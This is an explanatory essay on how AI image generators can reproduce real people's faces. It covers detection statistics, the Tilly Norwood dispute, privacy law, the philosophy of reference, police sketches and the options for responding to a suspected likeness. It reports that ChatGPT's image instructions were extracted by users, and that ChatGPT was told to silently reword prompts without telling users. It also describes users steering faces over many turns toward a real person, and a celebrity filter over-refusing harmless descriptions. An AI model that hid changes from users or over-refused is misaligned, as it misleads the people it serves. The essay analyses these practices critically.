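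All of these measurements come from photographs of real people, mostly well-lit portraits, and NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. A company should repeat them on faces from its own generator.

### Telling a learned face from a coincidence

A correct match doesn't show whether the model has learned the person's face or the resemblance is a coincidence, and the company may want to treat the two differently. It can retrain a model that keeps producing someone's face, for example, but retraining wouldn't prevent coincidences.

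The usual test for learned faces compares each generated face with the most similar face in the training data and counts it as a leak if the similarity score passes a fixed threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can fail completely. The researchers examined nine collections of synthetic faces made by other researchers to train face recognition. By this test, all or nearly all of the synthetic faces were too similar to someone in the photograph collection CASIA-WebFace. But this was also true of faces from generators that had not been trained on CASIA-WebFace, which the researchers call phantom leakage.

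The arithmetic above explains most of this result. The threshold allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, and CASIA-WebFace contains 494,000 images, so a face unrelated to anyone in the dataset should match about 494 of them by chance.

A published rate of accidental matches can be unreliable. At a rate of one in 1,000, each synthetic face should accidentally match about 70 of the 70,000 photographs in the FFHQ collection, so every synthetic face should fail the test. But one recognition network flagged only 1.2% of the faces in a synthetic collection called CemiFace, and another flagged 98.5%. The team had set every threshold in the same way, using pairs from another set of photographs, so the rate evidently doesn't carry over to new pictures.

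Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose comparing the generated faces with real lookalikes instead. For each real person, they find the most similar face belonging to somebody else. This shows how much unrelated people in the collection naturally resemble each other. For each synthetic face, they also find the most similar real face. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

where f_S describes how the synthetic faces' highest scores are distributed, and F_R(x) is the share of real people whose closest lookalike scores below x. In plain terms, SO is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest real person than a randomly chosen real person is to their nearest lookalike. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces resemble real people as much as real people resemble each other, and a higher value is a sign of leakage. To reduce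 the influence of any one network, the team averaged the scores of five.

When the team averaged all the images of each person before comparing, only three of the nine collections scored above 50 against any set of real photographs. CemiFace reached 93.3, SFace2 68.5 and IDNet 57.1, each against photographs used to develop its faces. Five of CemiFace's 55 images per person were copies of real photographs, which explained part of its score, but the score stayed near 89 without them. To check the measure, the team mixed real faces into another collection, and SO rose steadily as the share of real faces increased.

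SO describes a whole collection, and computing it requires the real photographs, which companies rarely publish. For a single suspicious picture, the researchers still recommend direct comparison, manual inspection and several recognition networks. But lookalikes can also serve as a baseline for one person. If a generated face is closer to an actress than to any of 10,000 unrelated women of her age and colouring, the resemblance probably isn't a coincidence, but it is weak evidence if 50 of those women are equally close. Anyone making this comparison has to check that the 10,000 don't include mislabelled photographs of the actress herself, which would look like perfect lookalikes.

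In the same paper, the ten real photographs most similar to a typical synthetic face showed six to eight different people, and in most collections one person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces. So if all ten photographs nearest to a generated face show the same woman, that is some evidence that the model has learned her face, provided the gallery has at least ten photographs of her and of most other people. It could still be a coincidence, and generating more pictures with new seeds would help to test that.

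### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

The dispute over Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress created by the film company Particle 6, shows how hard detection is in practice. In STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, the performer Briony Monroe says that Norwood looks strikingly like her, especially in one medieval-themed picture, and that people around her reacted the same way. She also says that Norwood's appearance changes in every clip and picture. Her trade union, Equity, has sought legal advice. Particle 6 told STV News that the resemblance is coincidental, that it hadn't used Monroe's likeness or image "in any way", and that it had developed the character from scratch.

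The company may be sincere and still be wrong. Its staff know whether they uploaded a photograph of Monroe or described her in a prompt. But if they used an image model trained on pictures from the web, they can't know which of those pictures influenced the result. Dominic Lees, who studies the use of AI in film at the University of Reading, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that training data for such tools in general is a "black box" and that even the developer doesn't know where an output came from.

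However, Norwood was always likely to look strikingly like somebody. Suppose a picture of her has only a one-in-a-million chance of strikingly resembling any particular young woman. If a million women are of roughly the right age and colouring, the chance that it resembles at least one of them that closely is again 63%. Particle 6 has published many pictures, which raises the chance further. The woman who is resembled may well be a performer who follows news about AI actresses, and the press would hear from her and not from the others. These numbers are invented, and the argument would apply equally if Particle 6 had copied Monroe's face, so it means only that one striking picture can't settle the matter.

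Coincidence seems somewhat more likely than copying, though the published evidence is weak. The complaint centres on one picture of a character whose face keeps changing, whereas a character modelled on Monroe should resemble her fairly consistently. An image model usually needs hundreds of captioned photographs to learn a face, and there is no public count of such photographs of her. A proper investigation would compare many Norwood pictures with Monroe and with several hundred unrelated actresses, using more than one recognition network. It would also need the prompts, reference pictures and early drafts, which only Particle 6 can supply.

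The answer affects who is to blame more than it affects Monroe. If people who know her recognise her in the medieval picture on their own, it is a likeness to them even if it came about by chance. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reports that the character has been cast in a film, which may raise the stakes.

### People whose faces the system doesn't have

A celebrity filter probably wouldn't have flagged the picture as a likeness of Monroe, since she is not widely famous. To protect private people from likenesses, a company would need their faces. Collecting everyone's face would be a serious invasion of privacy, and it would make the error rate much worse, as the arithmetic for a million people shows.

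One compromise is to let people enrol, as YouTube does with its likeness detection, which looks for enrolled people in newly uploaded videos. YouTube first offered it to a limited group of creators and extended it to politicians and journalists in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube later announced that it would open the service to all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*.

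To enrol, a creator submits a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube builds a template from that video and from the creator's own uploads, and scans each new video once for a match. The creator then sees a list of possible matches, some of which are genuine footage of them, and can request removal. YouTube takes parody and satire into account and doesn't grant every request.

This design handles false matches quite well because the enrolled creator reviews them. If the system confuses two people, the creator spends a minute reviewing a stranger's video, and nothing is removed. An image generator can't easily do the same. Videos on YouTube are mostly public, but a user's generated pictures are private until the user shares them, and sending them to a stranger who might be the person shown would violate the user's privacy. Sending an intimate picture could also harm the person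 the review is meant to protect. A generator would therefore have to act on its matches automatically or employ reviewers.

Enrolment also leaves many people out. YouTube's service is for adults who own or manage a channel, and it isn't available in some countries. Someone whose former partner makes fake pictures of them may not want to give a technology company an ID and a face scan, and may not learn about the problem until the pictures exist. Unless a service for image generators worked across companies, people would have to enrol with each one.

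Biometric privacy laws limit how companies can use face recognition without consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, from 2008, requires written notice and a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims under that law over its photo-tagging feature. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet. A company therefore can't lawfully build a database this way in Europe, even if its only purpose is to protect the people in it.

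Consent from the people in the gallery doesn't cover the other faces that a search processes. YouTube has to scan every face in a video, including children's, to find enrolled creators. It says it immediately discards everyone else's data and can't identify them. It relies on consent for enrolled creators and on "legitimate interests" for the rest of the processing. The GDPR's exceptions for biometric identification don't include legitimate interests, so YouTube's position seems to depend on the argument that it isn't identifying the other people. That argument is plausible, but a court could disagree, because the system has to analyse each face to find out whether it matches.

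Face scanning is legally easier for a generator than for YouTube. Scanning an invented face violates nobody's privacy, so the legal difficulty is mostly about the gallery of real faces used for comparison. But when a user uploads a photograph for editing, the generator is in the same position as YouTube, because the photograph may show a real person.

A company must also be able to remove people who change their minds. YouTube says it deletes a creator's template when the creator turns the feature off, and otherwise keeps it for up to three years after the last sign-in. Deleting one person may not be simple with some of the fast search indexes that NIST describes, so a company should check this before it promises deletion.

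### Video and voice

A video check usually examines a sample of frames, because comparing every frame would take more computation and add little. OpenAI's 2024 card for Sora lists a sampling rate of two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. The card also mentions a classifier for misuse of likeness but gives no sampling rate or score for it. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, so the published rates amount to at most 40 and 20 frames per clip.

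Checking only sampled frames can miss a brief appearance. If a face is visible for 0.3 seconds, sampling one frame per second has a 30% chance of catching it, and sampling two has a 60% chance. This matters more for montages and for users trying to avoid the check than for ordinary clips, where a character stays in view for several seconds.

Checking more frames also creates more chances for a false match. With 10,000 protected people and the same false match rate as before, a check of 40 independent frames per clip would wrongly flag 33% of clips that show none of those people. Neighbouring frames are far from independent because they show nearly the same face, so the true figure is between 1% and 33%. Requiring several frames to match the same person can reduce it, but the check would then miss some brief appearances.

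Changing viewpoints make it harder to detect a real person's likeness, because the face is often blurred or turned away. The usual remedy is to follow each face through the clip, pick out its clearest frontal frames and combine their embeddings. This works if the face stays the same. If it drifts and resembles a real person for only two seconds out of ten, averaging over the whole clip may hide the likeness, so the check should also look at the best-matching stretch separately. Gallery pictures from several angles help, and YouTube gets these from its creators' own videos. NIST runs a separate test for faces in video, so a company shouldn't assume that an algorithm's results on portraits will carry over to video.

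These checks do not detect voices. A clip can give an invented face a real singer's voice, or show someone from behind whom listeners immediately recognise by voice. A voice check works much like a face check. A network turns a recording into a list of numbers, which is compared with a gallery of enrolled voices, and the same arithmetic applies to false matches. According to YouTube's help page, likeness detection covers only faces, and the company is working to extend it to audio in 2026. Until then, people have to find imitations of their voice themselves and report them through the ordinary privacy complaint process.

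## Lookalike requests and the user's intention

Even a perfect detector could identify only whose face is in the picture, not whether the user wanted that person, wanted someone similar or had nobody in mind. People disagree about how much the user's intention should matter, and a distinction from the philosophy of language helps clarify the disagreement.

### Two ways to use a description

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) distinguishes two uses of phrases like "Smith's murderer". People who find Smith's body and see how brutal the killing was might say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. If Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in court, someone watching him might say the same sentence and mean Jones. This is the referential use, in which the description is only a way of pointing him out. If it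 turns out that Smith killed himself, the first remark was about nobody, but the remark in court was still about Jones, and he could fairly complain about it.

Requests work the same way. If someone says "Bring me the book on the table" and has a particular book in mind, they will be satisfied with that book even if it was lying beside the table. But if they have just heard that somebody put a book on their prize antique table, they want whichever book is on it.

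A user who asks for a stern headteacher with a grey bun and a tweed jacket may want any such person for a school play poster, or may be remembering their own headteacher. Donnellan wrote about phrases with "the", but phrases with "a" can also be used in both ways. The book example suggests a test. If a picture fits every word of the prompt and the user says "no, that's not her", the user has someone in mind, though that person may be imaginary.

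A user's knowledge that a description fits a real person doesn't settle whether the user means that person. Donnellan points out that a speaker who believes Jones is guilty can still use "Smith's murderer" attributively, to mean whoever murdered Smith, for instance to argue that anyone who killed in that way must be insane. Similarly, a novelist may know that a real politician fits a character's description and still not mean that politician.

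A description can also fit exactly one person without the speaker meaning them. Someone who predicted in 1960 that the Republican presidential candidate of 1964 would be a conservative wasn't talking about Barry Goldwater, although he became the candidate. So a prompt that fits only one person is evidence, but not proof, that the user meant them.

A lookalike request mixes the two uses. The user refers to a particular star, by name or by description, and asks for anyone who looks like that star. The person in the picture doesn't have to be anyone in particular but does have to resemble the star, and the closer the resemblance, the more certainly the result is a likeness of the star.

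### What a system can infer

In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Saul Kripke replied to Donnellan that the words of a description can refer to one person while the speaker means another. A company can look up whom the words fit, but it can't observe whom the user means. Smit's *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference* adds a notion that suits a company better, the public referent, which is whoever best fits all the publicly available evidence about whom the speaker means.

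Suppose a user asks for the first pilot to fly nonstop across the Atlantic, standing beside a plane in 1927. The description fits John Alcock, who made the flight in 1919 and died that year. The date suggests that the user means Charles Lindbergh, who flew across alone in 1927, so Lindbergh is the public referent. The user might be thinking of Amelia Earhart, but no system could infer that from the prompt.

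Some clues to whether the user wants a real person's likeness are stronger than others. A unique fact, such as an office or a prize, is a strong clue because it adds little to the description of a type. The word "lookalike" is strong evidence of whose face the user wants, but it does little to show that the request is harmless, since anyone can add it. A user who keeps correcting the output towards one face has a specific face in mind, though it may be that of a real person or an imagined character. The planned use can also be a clue. An advertisement for something that a star already endorses gains a lot if viewers think of the star, whereas a villain in a fantasy game doesn't need to resemble anyone.

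Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such clues:

odds after the clue = odds before × (how common the clue is among users who mean a real person / how common it is among the others)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 20 users who describe a politician in detail means a real one, so the odds are 1 to 19. If those users are ten times as likely as the others to keep correcting the face, several corrections raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so the user still probably doesn't mean a real politician. If the prompt also contains a fact that is true of only one person, and such facts are 20 times as common in those users' prompts, the odds become 200 to 19, or about 91%. Multiplying the numbers this way assumes that the clues are independent within each group.

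Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that cooperative hearers accept the referent the speaker presents, while hearers in a conflict with the speaker go by the one they perceive. A generator normally cooperates with its user, so it makes sense for it to accept the user's claim that a person is invented unless there is strong evidence against it. Someone who finds their own face in the picture has no such reason to accept that claim.

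### Four arguments

**Parity.** The main argument for treating implicit prompts and lookalike requests strictly is this:

1. The harm of an unwanted likeness lies in the picture and what people do with it.
2. A prompt without a name can produce the same picture as a prompt with one.
3. So a system should treat both requests alike.

The trouble is that a request isn't yet a picture. A system that decides beforehand has to consider how likely a likeness is:

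expected harm = P(likeness | request) × harm if the likeness appears

Suppose a name produces a likeness 80% of the time and a physical description does so 8% of the time, about the rate Hoag and colleagues found for descriptions of celebrities. The description then has a tenth of the expected harm, so refusing both equally would be hard to justify. Someone who favors treating them the same can answer that once the picture exists and shows the person, the probability is 1 in both cases. This seems right, but it limits the argument for equal treatment to finished pictures and to requests whose target the system has already identified.

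Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person if it has learned enough to produce that person's likeness without further information. If it hasn't, the likeness has to come from another source, such as a photograph the user uploads. The consequences for the person shown are similar in both cases, but different people are in a position to prevent them. When a user adjusts a generated face over many turns until it resembles a colleague, the user supplies the knowledge of what the colleague looks like.

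**Innocent intention.** Many users who run into a likeness filter will make an argument for leniency:

1. A user who meant nobody and got a real person's face did nothing wrong.
2. Refusing such a user treats them as a wrongdoer.
3. A system shouldn't treat innocent people as wrongdoers.
4. So it shouldn't refuse them.

The second premise is doubtful. A model can withhold a real person's likeness without accusing the user, just as a photo shop can ask a customer to return a stranger's prints that it handed over by mistake. The user might reply that real filters do feel like accusations, and the one in the Jennifer Lawrence case apparently refused to work on the picture for a while. That is a reason to make filters less accusatory, but it doesn't justify giving the user the likeness.

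Bariach and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the prompt "person" produces a defamatory picture of someone well known. They think such cases should be prevented upstream, for example by filtering the training data more carefully. Even so, a user who didn't intend the likeness becomes responsible if they publish the picture after learning whose face it shows.

If a company lets users depict a public figure by name, letting them do it by description seems no worse. The company already accepts the picture the name would produce, and the description can at most produce the same picture.

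However, a description may instead produce the likeness of a less famous person who fits it equally well, and who may be a private citizen or a child. The rule should therefore apply to whoever appears in the finished picture, rather than to the person the description was meant to fit. The argument is then sound, as long as the scene and the use are the same. It also removes one reason to suspect the user, because someone who is allowed to type the name has little reason to hide it. Where the company blocks the name, the argument does not support the user's request.

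**Nobody owns a type.** The last argument concerns everyone who happens to look like a star:

1. A star shares most of their visible features with many other people.
2. A filter that blocks every face near the star's will block many faces that only share those features.
3. Nobody is entitled to reserve a general look for themselves.
4. So a system shouldn't block a face just because it resembles a star's.

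One objection is that a recognisable face is much more specific than a type. Age, build and hair colour fit millions of people, but a lookalike request asks for the particular combination that makes viewers think of one person. The reply is that automated checks can't separate the two cleanly, so a filter with a wide margin around a star's face also blocks images of other people. Such a filter might have stopped Barbara Reynolds, the secretary who resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, from editing her own holiday photographs. This is a good argument against loose matching, but it doesn't justify generating a face that people who know the star would identify as the star.

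### Which harms depend on intention

Bariach and colleagues reviewed earlier research, mostly on deepfakes, and sorted the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups. They also considered whether each harm begins when someone makes the picture or only when someone distributes it. They didn't sort the harms by intention or recognition, so the last two columns of the table below are inferences from their descriptions. Sexual harms take up two rows because they can begin at either point.

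| Harm | Begins with | Does it need intention? | Does someone have to recognise the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational, such as a humiliating scene | distribution | no | yes |
| Sexual: using someone's identity for private gratification | making | yes | only the maker |
| Sexual: harassment and abuse | distribution | usually | yes, perhaps only the target |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | making | no | no |
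| Security, such as blackmail and fraud | distribution | yes | yes |
| Representational, such as stereotyped features or settings | making | no | no |
| Misinformation | distribution | no | yes |
| Illocutionary | distribution | no | yes |

An illocutionary harm occurs when someone is forced to make a statement they would rather not make, such as publicly denying that a fake picture is real. Private people suffer a version of this when they have to ask one platform after another to remove a picture. Misinformation harms also include a general loss of trust in pictures, which can happen even if nobody recognises the person shown.

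Most of these harms happen only if viewers recognise the person, and few require the user to have meant harm. This suggests that the user's intention should affect how the company treats the user, including whether it assumes good faith or takes action against the account. The decision to show the picture should depend mainly on who would recognise the face and what the picture is for. Intention still matters to that decision as evidence of how the picture is likely to be used. Sexual pictures for private gratification are an exception, because their purpose is itself part of the wrong.

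### Satire, doubles and invented characters

A satirist who describes a politician without naming them wants the audience to recognise the politician, so the request can't be defended on the grounds that the user had no real person in mind. The case for allowing it rests mainly on what the company already permits. If the company allows satire of politicians by name, it should allow the same cartoon from a description.

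A good motive doesn't make every such picture safe, though. Bariach and colleagues mention photorealistic pictures of Donald Trump's arrest that circulated around the time of his indictment. Someone may have made such a picture as a joke, but it can lose its caption after a few reposts. Bariach and colleagues suggest that a watermark identifying the picture as synthetic would remove much of the harm. A caricature needs a watermark less than a fake news photograph does.

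A user who requests a star's double for an advertisement may honestly say that the person in the picture isn't the star, but the audience doesn't hear this. In 2019 the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model who, according to the complaint, looked "strikingly similar" to her and had clothes and hair like those in one of her videos. If viewers would recognise the star in a generated double, the AI company should treat the request like one for the star.

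Arguing that the request was for a type of person, such as a glamorous woman of about 30, doesn't help an advertiser who started from a particular star and asked for a copy. Mockery can change the result. When an Israeli coffee company used an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of its competitor Nespresso, Israel's Supreme Court found that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the aim was to ridicule and not to imitate. The company's intention mattered partly because it affected what viewers would think.

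The case for leniency is strongest when a novelist is describing a character. The novelist usually means whoever fits the description, not a particular real person, but may reject 20 faces because none matches the one they have imagined. To a system, this looks much like a user steering towards a real person. If the final face is a well-known actor's, the novelist loses little by getting a different one, and probably wouldn't want readers to recognise the actor on the book cover. A novelist who secretly modelled the character on a neighbour does mean a real person, but the system will rarely find out.

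### A dead relative and a former partner

Suppose one user describes a late grandmother from memory and another describes a former partner. Both mean a specific private person and can correct the picture until it looks right, and their prompts may be nearly identical apart from the age. Parity holds almost trivially here because the model hasn't learned either face, so adding the name would hardly change the picture.

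The grandmother's portrait is a likeness for relatives, most of whom will probably be glad to have it. The main risk may be to the user's memory. Slashdot's *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* quotes Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, on this risk in an early program that turned witness descriptions into faces. She says people remember faces as wholes, so a list of features can produce a strikingly different face, which may then replace the hazy memory of the real one. The risk is worth mentioning to a grieving user, but it's hardly a reason to refuse.

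For the former partner, the scene and the purpose matter far more than how close the likeness is. If the conversation reveals whom the user means and the picture is sexual, the system should decline even if the likeness is poor, because this harm requires only that the maker has the person in mind. A fake picture of the former partner drunk at work isn't sexual, but it could obviously be used against them. An ordinary portrait that the user keeps is much less serious. A face gallery wouldn't help in any of these cases, so the system can rely only on the conversation, and a user who doesn't mention the relationship will often get the picture.

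### Police pictures of suspects

Police sketches are almost the same case as Donnellan's murder example. A detective who asks for a picture of the man who fired the shot means whoever fired it, while a witness who corrects the picture means the man they saw. Mike Bonasera, the forensic artist in Goodyear, Arizona, has the witness approve every AI picture, according to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025). So the police want a likeness of one real man that the public will recognise.

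Yet both pictures the department published in 2025 carried a notice that the image "does not depict a real person", as Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* reports. The notice is accurate in that nobody sat for the picture, but it is odd because readers are meant to recognise the face.

Bonasera told *The Washington Post* that most people now ignore pencil drawings, and that the first AI picture brought a "deluge of tips". The police say they use such pictures only to find leads, not as grounds for arrest. No arrest had followed, so it is unclear whether the extra attention helped.

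The detail the model added may have done harm. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that a drawing's vagueness is useful because it may reflect the best a witness can remember. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worries more about a face with "six subtle differences" than about one that is badly wrong. An innocent man could match the details that the model got wrong or made up.

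The newspaper also noticed that the first suspect looked a lot like an AI-made action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted a day earlier. The resemblance may only reflect a generator's default face for a white man with a thick moustache, but a default face can also lead the public to suspect the wrong man.

Sharpening a blurred photograph has the same weakness, since the model has to invent detail the camera didn't record. After the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people ran the FBI's blurry pictures of the suspect through chatbots and spread the results. This confused the public and complicated the investigation, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025). *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that a sheriff's office posted an AI-altered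 photograph to identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway. The sheriff later took it down and stopped altering suspect photographs with AI.

A generated face could also end up in a face recognition search. New York police did something close to a lookalike request in 2017, when officers decided that a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with Harrelson's photograph, as EFF recounts. Such a search is more likely to return people who look like the actor, whether or not they look like the suspect. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years that involved face recognition. With a generated face, the witness's mistakes and any details the model added would compound the errors in the search.

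The police's good intentions don't protect a bystander who resembles the picture. A generator could reasonably help with a picture that still looks like a drawing and decline to make a photorealistic image of a suspect for publication. Other official uses are easier to defend. CBS News' *Sacramento County coroner uses AI-generated image to help identify unhoused man* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a California coroner published an AI-generated picture of a homeless shelter resident who had died, hoping someone could identify him. Presumably the coroner could check the picture against the body, and a mistaken tip would be unlikely to get anyone arrested.

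MTLR's *Expanding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photographic Eyewitness Lineups* discusses generating "fillers", the faces shown beside the suspect's in a photo lineup, directly from the description of the culprit. A filler should fit the description without depicting anyone in particular, so a chance resemblance to a real person would do little harm unless the witness knew that person.

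## Ways to respond and what companies have chosen

A system that suspects a likeness can do more than show the picture or refuse. These are the main options:

| Response | What it protects | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Show the image | The user's freedom to make it | Nothing |
| Show it with a label | Viewers, from taking it for a photograph | Little, unless a visible mark spoils the picture |
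| Ask a question | The person shown, if the user answers honestly | An extra turn |
| Reword the prompt | The person shown, if the new words no longer lead to their face | Some of the meaning |
| Regenerate with a different face | The person shown | A short wait, and the face itself if the user wanted it |
| Change to a non-realistic style | Viewers, from being deceived | Realism |
| Decline | The person shown | The whole picture |

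Labels are easy to add, so companies use them widely. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI combines C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, with SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is harder to lose than the metadata, which disappears when someone takes a screenshot. But a label only identifies a picture as AI-made, and a humiliating scene can hurt the person in it even if everyone knows it's fake.

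Changing the style has the same limit, since a cartoon can still be a likeness. The new style also has to look drawn or painted. Outside experts who tested DALL·E 3 for OpenAI in 2023 found that some style changes, such as imitating security-camera footage, made invented events more believable.

Asking the user helps when the system can't tell whether they mean a real person and the answer would change its response. Users can lie, and if an app sends prompts automatically, there may be nobody to answer. Asking can still discourage misuse, because a false statement about consent gives the company a clear reason to close the account.

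When a model produces a learned face by accident, regenerating the picture is usually the best response. If the face appears in a share q of the pictures for a prompt, the chance that k new attempts all show it is qᵏ. At q = 0.3, three attempts all fail less than 3% of the time, but at q = 0.9 they all fail 73% of the time. When q is that high, the system also has to steer the model away from the face.

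OpenAI built something like this for sexually suggestive pictures that users hadn't asked for. When DALL·E 3's output classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the removal of noise. Roughly speaking, this changes the distribution the model samples from to

p(image | prompt) × (1 − m(image))ʷ

where m is the classifier's estimate that the picture is suggestive and w sets how hard it pushes. The same method could work for likenesses if m were the estimated chance that the picture shows a protected person. The face classifier would have to cope with half-finished, noisy pictures, and an autoregressive model would need a different technique. OpenAI's 2023 system card describes the method only for suggestive images.

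How sure a system should be before it acts depends on the burden its response places on the user and the harm a likeness would do. If the burden is c and showing a real person's likeness would do harm H, the response is worthwhile when the probability of a likeness exceeds c/H. Suppose an unwanted but ordinary likeness does 20 units of harm, a new face burdens the user by 1 unit and a refusal by 10. The system should then generate a new face when the probability is above 5% and refuse only when it is above 50%. In the earlier example with 10,000 protected people, 8.3% of flags were right, which would justify a new face but not a refusal. If the scene would do 1,000 units of harm, the system should refuse above 1%. The units are invented, and the calculation assumes that the response prevents all of the harm, but it shows why a single threshold for every response makes little sense.

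### What a refusal should say

Explaining a flag by saying "this looks like X" is a bad idea, because a user who has been adjusting a face towards a real person learns that they have succeeded. The explanation will also often be false, since most flags from a large gallery are mistakes.

A refusal that names the person is worse when that person is private. Suppose people can enrol their faces for protection, and a user uploads a photo of an enrolled stranger for editing. If the refusal names the stranger, the user learns who they are. The safeguard then works as a face search service, and enrolling has made the stranger less safe.

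Leaving out the name helps, but the message can still confirm a match. Scenario, a company that offers other developers' models, says on its help page *Content Policy & Copyright* that users see "Detected likeness to public figure(s)" when a reference picture for ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 matches a well-known face. Using one message for everyone is safer, because a different message for private people would reveal who had enrolled.

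Blocking a prompt without explanation is hard on honest users. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, ApsidD describes asking Google's image model for "President of a country is meeting with president of another country". The system reported success but returned no picture. A prompt for one president worked, and the original prompt worked on another Google site. A reply suggested that a safety mechanism for political figures was probably responsible, but the user had no way to check. In another forum thread, *Request for Allowlist*, a developer complains that Google's celebrity filter blocks descriptions such as a woman with pastel hair, bold brows and trendy streetwear. If that's accurate, the filter is over-refusing, but this developer at least knew which filter was responsible.

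A better message might be: "This picture may look like a real person, so I can't show it. I can try a different face or make it a cartoon." It doesn't accuse the user or name anyone, and the word "may" makes clear that the check can be wrong. Users should also be able to appeal, as Scenario allows for the checks it runs itself.

The system can be more open about who the person is when the prompt already makes that obvious. Someone who asks for the sixteenth president of the United States learns nothing from hearing the name Lincoln. But if the system had to search the web to find out who holds a minor local office, it shouldn't reveal the name in a refusal.

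Each retry also gives the check another chance to miss a likeness. If the check catches 90% of likenesses and its misses are independent, a user whose attempts produce ten likenesses has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. After several flags for the same face, the system should stop retrying and suggest changing the description.

### How DALL·E 3 reworded names

Rewording is the best publicly documented response, because OpenAI published examples and users extracted the instructions. One of OpenAI's test prompts described Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt. ChatGPT changed the name to "A political leader" and kept the rest. In another prompt, about LeBron James riding in the Kentucky Derby, it changed the name to "A professional basketball player".

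The instructions behind this appear in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. ChatGPT had to "silently modify" any description containing "names or hints or references of specific people", keeping only sex and build. The instructions also covered prompts that identify a person by title instead of name, so "president" became "politician" and "Pope" became "religious figure".

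OpenAI never officially confirmed the text, but it is very probably genuine. The Decoder found that ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, and the software developer Simon Willison extracted it separately. Willison (2023) argues in *Now add a walrus* that language models are very good at repeating earlier text, and says he knows of no leaked prompt that turned out to be wrong.

A few months later the wording changed. Conitzer and Leben, in an article on Oxford University's AI ethics site, quote instructions from February 2024. For any public figure "referred to by name", ChatGPT was to draw people who "might resemble them in gender and physique" but who "shouldn't look like them". tykimos (2024), in *Exploring the DALLE Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT*, found the same words in July, which makes the reported instruction about as well supported as a leak can be.

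The instruction was sensible in itself, because sex gives about one bit of information and build perhaps two more, far short of the 13 bits needed to pick out one of 10,000 learned faces. But the image model received only the reworded prompt, and without the name it had no way to steer away from that person's likeness. Preventing a likeness therefore depended on ChatGPT choosing vague enough words, and OpenAI's own examples show that it didn't always do so. The description it substituted for Nelson Mandela gave his age, race, profession and reputation. "A professional basketball player" has the same weakness as "a famous pop-star".

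This is the irony of removing names: a request that any blocklist would catch becomes an implicit prompt.

The 2024 instructions were even odder for private people. If a user named one, ChatGPT was to "ask the user to describe what they look like", on the grounds that it lacked this information. ChatGPT was therefore requesting an implicit prompt. A single description rarely produces a likeness, but it is the first step of the many-turn method that can.

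The later rule for public figures was also narrower than the 2023 text, since it applied to names and no longer mentioned hints. The rule for copyrighted characters, however, forbade describing them "directly / indirectly". ChatGPT's written rules therefore restricted descriptions of Mario more than descriptions of a living politician.

Rewording has drawbacks for ordinary users too. OpenAI acknowledged that it can change the meaning of a prompt and may not match what the user wants. When ChatGPT added the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park, the background also changed. In another example, rewording added two human onlookers to a scene about tiny potato kings.

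Not telling users about the change is the hardest part to defend. A user who asked for a politician and got a stranger might reasonably think the model was bad at faces. Users could read the new prompt by clicking on the picture, as Willison noted, but few would think to look. Conitzer and Leben argue for making such measures public, partly so that other people can find flaws in them. Adding a short note that the system has changed the person would take almost no effort.

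### OpenAI's policy from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it tried to prevent pictures of any public figure. It cited misinformation and "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation". OpenAI reportedly instructed ChatGPT to decline such requests and suggest other ideas, but also to reword them without telling the user, so two people with similar prompts could get quite different treatment.

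OpenAI reversed this policy on 25 March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o. In the system card addendum, which Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, OpenAI said it would end its general block on images of adult public figures. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, along with violent, hateful and erotic material, and public figures could opt out. The company hoped this would allow "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

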